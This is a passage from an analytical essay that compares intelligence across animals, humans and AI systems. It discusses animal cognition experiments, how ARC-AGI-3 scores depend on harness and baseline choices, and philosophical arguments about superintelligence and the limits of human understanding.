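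Four brackets can be pecked in 24 orders, two of them nested, so a crow pecking at random would produce a nested order about 8% of the time. But a crow that had learned only to peck opening brackets before closing ones would produce a nested order half the time and a crossed one, such as ( [ ) ], the other half. The useful comparison is therefore between nested and crossed orders. The crows favoured nested ones, and still did with three pairs of brackets.

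This is good evidence that crows can nest brackets, and it rules out the simplest version of the claim that only humans can. It doesn't show that crows follow a rule that works at any depth of nesting. A crow might close the last bracket it opened because that one is freshest in its memory, and Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot argued in 2023 that ordinary learning by association explains the results. The brackets also had no meaning, whereas a listener uses the nesting in the sentence about the dog to work out who scratched whom.

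### Kanzi and the calls of wild bonobos

In a compositional system, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same parts but different meanings. A system can be compositional without being recursive. For instance, a language that allowed exactly two words per sentence could still give every pair its own meaning.

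The best evidence that an ape can understand such combinations comes from Kanzi, the bonobo who could tell water in the coke from coke in the water. He picked up symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported his responses to 660 spoken English requests, many of them odd enough that he was unlikely to have heard them before. He carried out 72%, and a two-year-old girl called Alia carried out 66%. In many trials the speaker was out of sight and the people with Kanzi wore headphones, to prevent cues like those Clever Hans used.

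For most requests, however, knowing the words is enough. Someone who understands only "put", "ball" and "fridge" will probably put the ball in the fridge. The linguist Robert Truswell pointed out in 2017 that Kanzi did much worse when he had to treat several words as one unit. When he was asked to hand over two things, he often handed over only one. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute these errors to his limited memory. Truswell thinks Kanzi did not group words into phrases at all. A longer request for a single object could help distinguish the two explanations, because it would demand more memory without requiring him to join two nouns.

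Kanzi shows what an ape can do with a human upbringing and human symbols, so he belongs in the top right cell of the first table. Recordings of wild bonobos show how they communicate without human training. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed 700 such recordings from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each call they noted about 300 details of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They treated these circumstances as the call's meaning and measured how closely the meaning of each combination of calls was related to the meanings of its parts.

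Four combinations of two calls met the test for compositionality. In one, the combination had the meanings of both calls, as "blond dancer" describes someone who is blond and also a dancer. In the other three, one call seemed to modify the other, as in "bad dancer", which describes someone who dances badly but isn't necessarily a bad person.

The study weakens the claim that only humans combine meaningful signals in this way. But researchers inferred the calls' meanings from when bonobos made them. To test whether listeners combine these meanings, researchers could play them recordings of each call alone and of both together. The combinations also had only two parts, so they are not evidence of recursion.

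### Culture that builds on itself

Many animals learn from each other. Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on the claim that only humans can learn things from others that they could not have invented themselves. Some researchers had used that claim to explain why only human culture accumulates.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and their colleagues built a box in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach sugar water. The first step brought no reward, and none of the bees left alone with the box for up to 24 days learned to open it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. Of 15 bees that then foraged beside a trained bee, five learned the whole sequence, although they never got the extra reward.

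Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a machine that released peanuts. To get the peanuts, the chimpanzees had to fetch a ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. In three months none of them worked it out. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

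No experiment can show that an animal could never have invented something. If each chimpanzee had a 1% chance of finding the solution, there would still be about a 50% chance that all 66 would fail. But a group needs only one inventor, so this possibility hardly weakens the case for animal culture. A more serious limitation is that humans supplied the invention in both experiments. Neither showed animals repeatedly improving on what they had learned and passing on the improvements. Children came closer to this in the puzzle-box experiment described earlier, where only they reached the third stage. Laland and Seed report that the children who got furthest also imitated more and received more teaching and spoken instruction.

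Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued later in 2024 that human culture differs from animal culture because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. A young leafcutter ant queen carries some of her mother's fungus away to start a new colony, and ants have been passing on and changing their crop in this way for millions of years. Morgan and Feldman think that such traditions accumulate until they reach a limit, while human culture can go on producing new kinds of things. They suggest this is partly because people can plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals, such as finding a clean pan in order to cook eggs. If so, the nesting that Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch looked for in grammar may matter just as much outside grammar.

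This is again a difference of range, and it is as hard to prove as the others. Early humans made much the same stone handaxes for over a million years. An observer halfway through that period would have had good reason to think their culture had reached its limit too. It may have needed larger populations or a better language to develop further, and no one can be sure that another species' traditions would stay limited under those conditions.

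### What this does to the functional definition

Culture changes the information an agent has to respond to. In the two-feeder example, the quick bird needs 10 trials to learn what the red light means and earns 770 seeds in 100 trials. A person whose neighbour explains the light beforehand earns 800. The person did better but was not necessarily more intelligent, because the best response to the neighbour's good advice was to follow it. A judge who scores them both against 800 will count the neighbour's knowledge as the person's ability.

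Culture also changes what an agent can do with the same information. Anyone who sees 47 × 36 has enough information to find the answer, 1,692, but few people could do so without written numerals and a method that other people took centuries to develop. Language may similarly help people think about minds. In the 1970s and 1980s, deaf children in Nicaragua who had never shared a language came together in new schools and created one. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found in 2009 that adults from the first group of pupils were worse at understanding false beliefs than younger signers, who had learned a richer version of the language. The older group improved after learning more signs for mental states.

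A remembered method is also information in memory, so where to draw the line between information and its use is partly a choice. The judge should draw it in advance and report two separate results, one for tasks that nobody has explained to the agent and one for tasks where it can use everything its group has to offer. The island child would be at little disadvantage on the first measure but at a very large one on the second.

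The second measure still reflects something about the individual. A chimpanzee can't read, so a book in its enclosure gives it no information, but a demonstration does if the chimpanzee can follow it. An agent that ignores a skilled neighbour is failing to use available information, like the man who steps into the road without looking. Learning from others is therefore part of responding well, and on present evidence it is one of the abilities in which even very young children are furthest ahead of other animals.

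## How to rank present AI systems against humans

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they draw on a large part of human culture in every test, like an educated adult and unlike a crow. Anyone ranking a model against people has to choose the tasks, the people, the tools and time allowed, and whether to count only results or also the experience behind them, and any of these choices can reverse the ranking.

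Time is the simplest example. In 2024 the research organisation METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now obsolete, but a shorter time limit still favours whichever side gains less from extra time.

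### Which people to compare with

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70% and the leading models 85–88%. A system that scored 50% would be well below these experts but well above most people outside the field, who would have to guess among four answers and get about 25%.

The paper proposes using the world's population as the standard. If a share *p* of all people could answer a question, its level is −log₁₀ *p*, so a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. In one question, students use a given formula to work out how fast a man with a step of 0.80 metres is walking. In an international sample of 15-year-olds, 19% got it right, which would put it at level 0.72. If only 5% of all people could do it,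 its level would be 1.3, and a system that answered such questions correctly 10% of the time would be worse than the students but better than humanity as a whole.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the paper has language models estimate how one would do. To check the method, the researchers gave the models one group's results and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles taken mostly by Americans, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for assuming that everyone does as well as the group. On a school mathematics and science test used in many countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the same assumption. The predictions were least reliable for a group of countries that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, but a world standard most needs reliable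 predictions for varied groups like this one.

A world standard is also lower than most people would expect, because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia. Levels on different scales are not equivalent. By the paper's estimates, moving up one level in task length divides the number of people who succeed by about 32, while moving up one level in spatial reasoning divides it by only about 1.3.

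A judge can also compare a machine with a group of people instead of an individual. ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so people as a group score 100%. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* quotes the designers' figure that, on average, 75% of the people who tried a puzzle solved it. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, so it ranks above the average person but below the group.

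### How ARC-AGI-3 scores machines against people

The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, measures how well a player copes with something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

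The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, it scores (*h* ÷ *a*)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%. Thinking time doesn't affect the score, because only moves in the game count as actions.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each of five levels. A machine takes 10 actions on the first level, 20 on the second, 20 on the third and 40 on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5, so its score for the game is

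(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625) ÷ 15 = 17%

If the score depended only on which levels it finished, with the same weights, it would get 67%.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The selection process guaranteed that this is true of people as a group. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on these public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results.

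The baseline was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best player on each level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the Foundation left out the best player to avoid freak results. The Foundation later switched to the median of the players who finished the level. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player 40, a machine that took 40 would score 25% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize reported that this change and another together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the leading models scored below 1% at the time. The choice of baseline matters much more for a machine close to human performance.

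### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the new model on one of the private sets. The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The table gives the results for several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

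| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI fixed two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for only about 42 full grids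 of 4,096 squares, even at one character per square.

The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the provider's harness is the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the test. Such software can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. With one specially built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

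TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the provider's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. That shows how much memory matters, but the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same memory settings and scored only 38.3% on easier games, which means much of Astra's score must come from the model itself.

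Neither harness gives the model exactly what people had. People saw a picture, while the model receives the grid as text. *ARC-AGI-3* says that this format does not hold models back, since the specially built harness used it too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disagrees; its subtitle says that perception, not planning, governs the test. If it is right, low scores partly measure how hard the games are for models to perceive. On the other hand, the models could write notes, which people were not able to do.

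With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It clearly beat typical first-time players but fell just short of dominance. People cost far less, however. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while testers received about $13 per attempt and another $5 if they succeeded. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two scores at the end of October.

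### Results or experience

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs from its first move in a game. By that measure, Astra learns faster than most people. But the count could also include experience from before the game. By one common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words, over 100,000 times as many. People also inherit the results of a long evolution, and nobody knows how to convert that into a number of words. Chollet's definition of intelligence requires adjusting for both prior experience and inheritance, so it can't yet rank Astra against a person.

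Practice on similar tasks makes this comparison harder. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that AI models had trained on puzzles like those in the two earlier tests, whether or not their developers intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 took ARC-AGI-2, it correctly matched numbers to colours without being told the code. Claude Opus 5 may have benefited from similar practice on ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed it after the format became public. Its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of similar games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

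Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a score on any test of what a system can currently do reflects both its capacity and the tasks it has already seen. They conclude that performance can't define intelligence. Someone who holds the functional definition can accept the first point without accepting the conclusion. Responses that are good because of practice are still good, but the score is then a weaker predictor of how the system will do on tasks it hasn't practised.

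### Strange intelligence

Astra compares with people very differently in mathematics than on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems on which most people would score close to zero. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra was compared with ordinary members of the public, many of whom finished the games. GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were even more uneven. OpenAI says the model had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. A person who could solve those problems would probably not find the games as hard as Sol did.

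Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call a mind strange to the extent that it works differently from ours. They expect AI to remain strange, combining abilities far above ours with others far below in ways that we don't see in people. A single ridiculous mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't show that a person lacks it. We can also infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ test score, even if we can infer something about a person's.

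They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that one number can measure it, because the ranking would depend on how a judge divided and weighted the tasks. They also object to making human strengths the standard, since testing a dolphin on spelling would be as unfair as testing a human on echolocation.

The best reply is that abilities may go together closely enough for the choice of weights to make little difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share of the variation that a single factor explains is

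share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.7, one factor explains 73% of the variation. With a correlation of 0.2, it explains 27%.

Language models' abilities are often strongly correlated. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that, among 591 models, those that did well on one of 12 tests tended to do well on the rest. Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and his colleagues found that one factor explained nearly 80% of the variation between models on a set of standard tests. But in 2023 Ryan Burnell and his colleagues found that three factors described the abilities of 29 models better than one did.

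A large general factor can also come from the choice of models. If a school tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together, the children who ran faster would also know more words, because they were older. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better than older and smaller ones at almost everything. Among models of the same size and date, the factor could be much weaker. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* makes the related criticism that a population of models is a very unstable reference point because AI changes so fast.

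Even a perfect general factor among models would not place people on the same scale. In this made-up example, the three models rank in the same order on both tests:

| | Mathematics | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 5 |
| Model B | 50 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Person | 30 | 95 |

With any positive weights, C ranks above B and B above A. If both tests count equally, the person averages 62.5 and beats C, which averages 60. If mathematics counts double, C leads by 70 to about 52. The general factor is therefore useful for judging which of two similar models is more capable, but it doesn't answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about people and machines.

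### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers disagreed in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thought people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that every finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

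LeCun replied that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and that efficiency matters as well as what is possible in principle. He gave the example of the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible inputs. The number of possible rules for answering yes or no to each input is 2 raised to the power of that number, an exponent with 301,030 digits. If the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it can follow at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> rules, an exponent with only 16 digits. Brains can follow only a minute fraction of the possible rules.

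LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it applies to every possible computer, and nearly all of the missing rules are random lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Generality in Hassabis's sense doesn't separate a person from a simple computer, because with unlimited time and memory even a very simple programmable machine could compute anything computable. Hassabis is talking about range, while LeCun is talking about efficiency within a range. Ranking a person against a machine requires knowing how well each does on particular tasks in limited time, which neither argument settles.

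### Giving machines the tests used on animals

Researchers have also tested machines on tasks designed for animals. These tasks have the advantage of needing no language. In the Animal-AI environment, which Matthew Crosby and his colleagues introduced in 2019, a simulated animal moves around a three-dimensional arena looking for balls that stand for food. The tasks copy experiments from animal psychology, such as taking a detour around a barrier or remembering food that has gone out of sight.

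In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and his colleagues compared 30 AI systems with 52 children aged six to ten. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children were much better at taking detours, finding hidden food and working out where food must be by ruling out other places. The AI systems had learned by trial and error in the virtual arena, while the children may have played many other video games. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from experience.

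In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and his colleagues tested language models that could also process images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without special training, the models could do some of the tasks, but they did worse than the children. Those models are now two years old. On ARC-AGI-3 the best official score in the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, so we can't assume a model like Astra would lose to a six-year-old in the arena.

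### Which rankings the results allow

A judge can rank Astra above the typical successful first-time player of the ARC-AGI-3 games if both keep their memories and the score depends on how few actions each takes. The judge can also rank it above almost everyone in research mathematics. In the Animal-AI arena, children rank above the language models of 2024, but how newer models compare is an open question.

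None of these results ranks Astra against people in general. ARC Prize calls Astra's performance on the games a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the games, unlike real life, have fixed rules and goals. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work, although OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence refers to economically valuable work.

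Two agents can both meet a standard even if no one can rank them, just as two people can both pass a driving test without anyone knowing who drives better. Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe a *Nature* article in which the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, judged by a series of increasingly demanding tests. Chen and his colleagues could be right even if no overall ranking is possible. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that such a series is only as good as its tests. They cite the very low ARC-AGI-2 scores of systems that had mastered its predecessor, but that example is out of date, since Claude Opus 5 has scored 90.4%.

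## How to judge whether a machine could exceed humans as humans exceed animals

A machine would exceed people as people exceed chimpanzees only if it could do things that people can't do even with more time, better tools and a patient explanation. No chimpanzee will finish a crossword, however long it tries. GPT-6 Astra's advantage in the ARC-AGI-3 games was different, because it was more efficient than the typical successful player, but those players finished the games too.

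### Faster, larger and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the tasks people can do.

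A million very fast chimpanzees would never translate a long novel. One human translator working a thousand times faster than usual would finish within the hour. Three hundred translators with a few pages each might finish in a day, though they would then have to agree on the characters' names.

Bostrom's evidence for the third form is this difference between people and other animals, and the differences between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. For example, someone who can't recognise faces may be as quick and clever as anyone else, yet fail at something most four-year-olds do without trying. A machine might similarly have an ability that all people lack. These cases show that minds can differ in quality, but they don't show that such an ability exists.

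Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually lead to the others, since a fast enough mind could spend its extra time designing a better one. But a chimpanzee sped up a million times would presumably not design a human brain, so the claim holds only if people have already passed some threshold that apes have not.

### Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, draws intelligence as a line that runs from a mouse on the left to a chimpanzee, then to a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, with a long empty stretch to their right. He thinks people put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends because they deal socially only with other people. Both men have the same brain parts, and he supposes that minor genetic differences explain the remaining gap between them. When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist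 Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates Yudkowsky's claim and adds other measures, including the number of neurons and performance on various tasks.

Both could be right, because the line has no units. Einstein belongs next to the dull man if it measures brain anatomy, but the dull man belongs next to the mouse if it measures discoveries in physics, since neither has made any. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* likewise notes that performance is hard to put on a single scale.

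The empty space to the right of Einstein on Yudkowsky's scale is also only drawn in, and isn't evidence of how far intelligence can go. The similarity of human brains is a good reason to doubt that Einstein's was close to the best possible, but it doesn't show what a better one could achieve. Yudkowsky fills the space with planet-sized brains from science fiction, and admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

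### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks nothing can exceed people in kind. In Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, he bases this on two kinds of universality. First, a human brain can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. Second, people can create and understand any explanation. He thinks the second ability is all or nothing, and that our extinct relatives who made campfires had it but no other living animal does. He guesses that the great apes differ from us by only a few thousand bytes of code.

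If a difference in kind means a difference in range, then on this view people and apes differ in kind, but people and machines never could. A machine might think faster or remember more, but Deutsch says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

The first kind of universality is standard computer science, but it doesn't separate people from apes. Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it precisely enough. His conclusion therefore depends on the second kind.

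Deutsch defends this view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it. If it is anything else, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch equates with believing in the supernatural.

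This doesn't follow, because something can have an explanation that some minds can't grasp. Quantum theory explains why metals conduct electricity, even though chimpanzees can't understand it.

Deutsch also argues that if no program we could run in our brains would ever achieve something, it must be physically impossible, because we would fail whatever we tried. Even if he is right that a suitable program exists for anything physically possible, people would still have to find it. Any explanation that fits into 1,000 letters and spaces is on a finite list, so in principle a person could find it by reading the list. But the list has more than 10<sup>1431</sup> entries, and the reader would still have to recognise the right one.

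Deutsch grants that he has no formal definition of explanatory universality. He thinks there can't be one, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation. He may be right, but without a formal definition, the claim lacks the sort of proof that supports the first kind of universality.

Readers discussing his book online raised a different objection, that limited memory can make some theories impossible to understand. One wrote that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic but would not have understood why he was doing it. Another replied that people can make as much extra memory as they need. That works for some tasks, since a learner whose memory is too small to recognise the pattern ABBA could write the letters down. Nobody knows whether notes would help with every theory, because some might require a person to consider many relations at once.

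### What speed alone would do

Even if Deutsch is right, a machine that was only faster than us could be far beyond us in practice. Suppose a machine performs a trillion steps in one second. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to do the same work, which is roughly the time since people painted lions on the walls of the Chauvet cave.

People can have a computer carry out the steps, as Deutsch suggests, and they will get the answer, though it is less clear whether they will understand it. If they instead add the computer to their own brains, they may understand the answer, but the claim is then about what people could become.

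*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates how fast human-style thinking could run on existing chips. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times. Even if imitating one firing took 1,000 switches in a row, the machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. The estimate is meant to illustrate what physics allows, and nobody knows how many steps human-style thinking needs.

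Faster thinking helps less when the thinker has to wait for something. If a research project takes ten years, half of it thinking and half waiting for mice to grow old, thinking 10,000 times faster shortens it to a little over five years.

### Problems that may be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that some problems are beyond us however long we work on them. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn thinks people are similarly closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. The explanation would be natural, and another kind of mind might find it easily.

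The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar argument in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*. A rat can learn complicated mazes, but nobody will ever train it to turn right at every prime number, because it has no concept of a prime. Chomsky sees no reason why people should be the only animals without such limits. He also thinks limits come with abilities, since the build that lets people run also prevents them from flying.

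This makes it likely that human understanding has limits, but doesn't identify any. A rat in a maze where the correct turns are at the prime numbers might memorise those at 2, 3, 5 and 7, and would reveal its limit only by failing at 11 and 13. We can recognise that limit because we know the rule, but to recognise our own we would need someone who knew the rule we were missing. A long record of failing to explain something is weak evidence of a limit. Around 1800 nobody could explain life without appealing to something beyond ordinary physics, yet Darwin's central idea, which came later, can be explained in a paragraph.

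Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory with having a true theory that never makes intuitive sense. McGinn's evidence is that explanations of consciousness leave us bewildered, which suggests only the second.

Chess has a clear example of a machine result that people can check but not fully understand. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, and one forced win takes 549 moves. A grandmaster can check that every move is legal and that the sequence ends in checkmate, but still have no idea what most of the moves are for.

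*The end of science?* (2020), which Vlerick and Boudry wrote with Taner Edis, adds that people can combine tools for thinking in endless ways. Anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery should therefore have to show that no combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. Nobody can meet that demand, because nobody can survey every combination. Requiring Deutsch's side to rule out every possible mystery would be just as unreasonable.

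A judge could get better evidence from a machine that had solved a problem people could not. People would get the solution, an explanation and plenty of time to study them, and then try a new problem of the same kind. If they solved it, the machine had been ahead in speed or knowledge. If they could only check the steps of the machine's solution, as the grandmaster does, the gap would be more like the one between us and chimpanzees. But they might also fail because the machine had explained its solution badly.

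### How much room the best response leaves

Under the functional definition of intelligence, no mind can do better than the best response to the available information. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so a ten-year-old who has learned to play perfectly will never lose to any machine, however intelligent. The machine might still beat careless opponents more often than the child would, by setting traps for them.

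Performance with the two feeders also has a limit. With only the red light to go on, a superintelligence would average 8 seeds a trial, the same as an attentive bird. It could do better only by finding more information, for example by hearing which feeder the seeds fell into.

Chess leaves much more room. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference *D* between two ratings predicts the weaker player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

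expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

With a gap of 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01 per game. That player can expect roughly one draw and 49 losses in 50 games. The best programs are several hundred points ahead of the best people.

The human range in chess is wider still. A casual player might be rated 800 and a world champion 2,800, which gives the casual player an expected score of about 0.00001 per game against the champion. By this measure, the champion is closer to the machines than to the casual player.

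Chess has a ceiling too, though nobody knows exactly where it is. Many experts suspect that perfect play leads to a draw. If they're right, a program could draw half its games against a perfect player. If it lost the rest, it would score 0.25, which corresponds to a gap of only about 191 rating points, so even a perfect player couldn't be 800 points ahead of it.

### Science, persuasion and prediction

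In some respects, people are probably far worse at science than it is possible to be. No one can read everything published in even one field, so there may be discoveries that someone could make without new experiments, just by reading the right two papers.

Other questions need more data, whoever analyses it. Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover without treatment, and a new drug either raises this to 51% or does nothing. A researcher would need results from about 27,000 patients to tell which is true and be right 95% of the time. A superintelligence with results from 100 patients would do little better than guess. It might design a more informative experiment, but somebody would still have to carry it out.

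How much even a perfect persuader can achieve depends on the listeners. Suppose that in an election with 100 voters, 45 have firmly decided to vote yes, 40 have firmly decided to vote no, and 15 are open to argument. A good campaigner who persuades five of the 15 gets 50 votes, which is a tie. A perfect one who persuades all 15 gets 60, which is only ten more but wins the election. We don't know how many real people are open to argument, or whether a much better persuader could also sway voters who seem firmly decided.

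The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that small intellectual advantages can bring large practical ones, citing the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. But the conquistadors in Mexico also had many thousands of local allies and brought smallpox. The example shows that one group can dominate another without being more intelligent, so dominance is poor evidence of a gap in intelligence.

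Machines probably have the least room to exceed humans in long-range prediction. In weather and other chaotic systems, small errors grow quickly. If errors double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Vlerick and Boudry also point out that if some natural processes are truly random, even a godlike mind couldn't predict their results with certainty. But a capable agent can sometimes make prediction unnecessary, just as a farmer with a full reservoir doesn't need to know when it will rain.

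### What the step from ape to human shows

Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of our brains. By the estimates given earlier, the human cortex has less than three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet people have been to the Moon. If such a modest increase made so much difference, another might too.

There is also little reason to think that evolution has produced the best possible design for intelligence. In his book, Bostrom suggests that humans may be about the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because the first species to become capable of it would have started one before evolving greater intelligence.

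The main objection is that much of what people have achieved came from culture. For most of the time people have had brains of about today's size, they had no farms, metal tools or writing. Bostrom answers that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond any ape's. People therefore don't need a large society to outdo apes, but even these bands inherit a language and many techniques from their ancestors.

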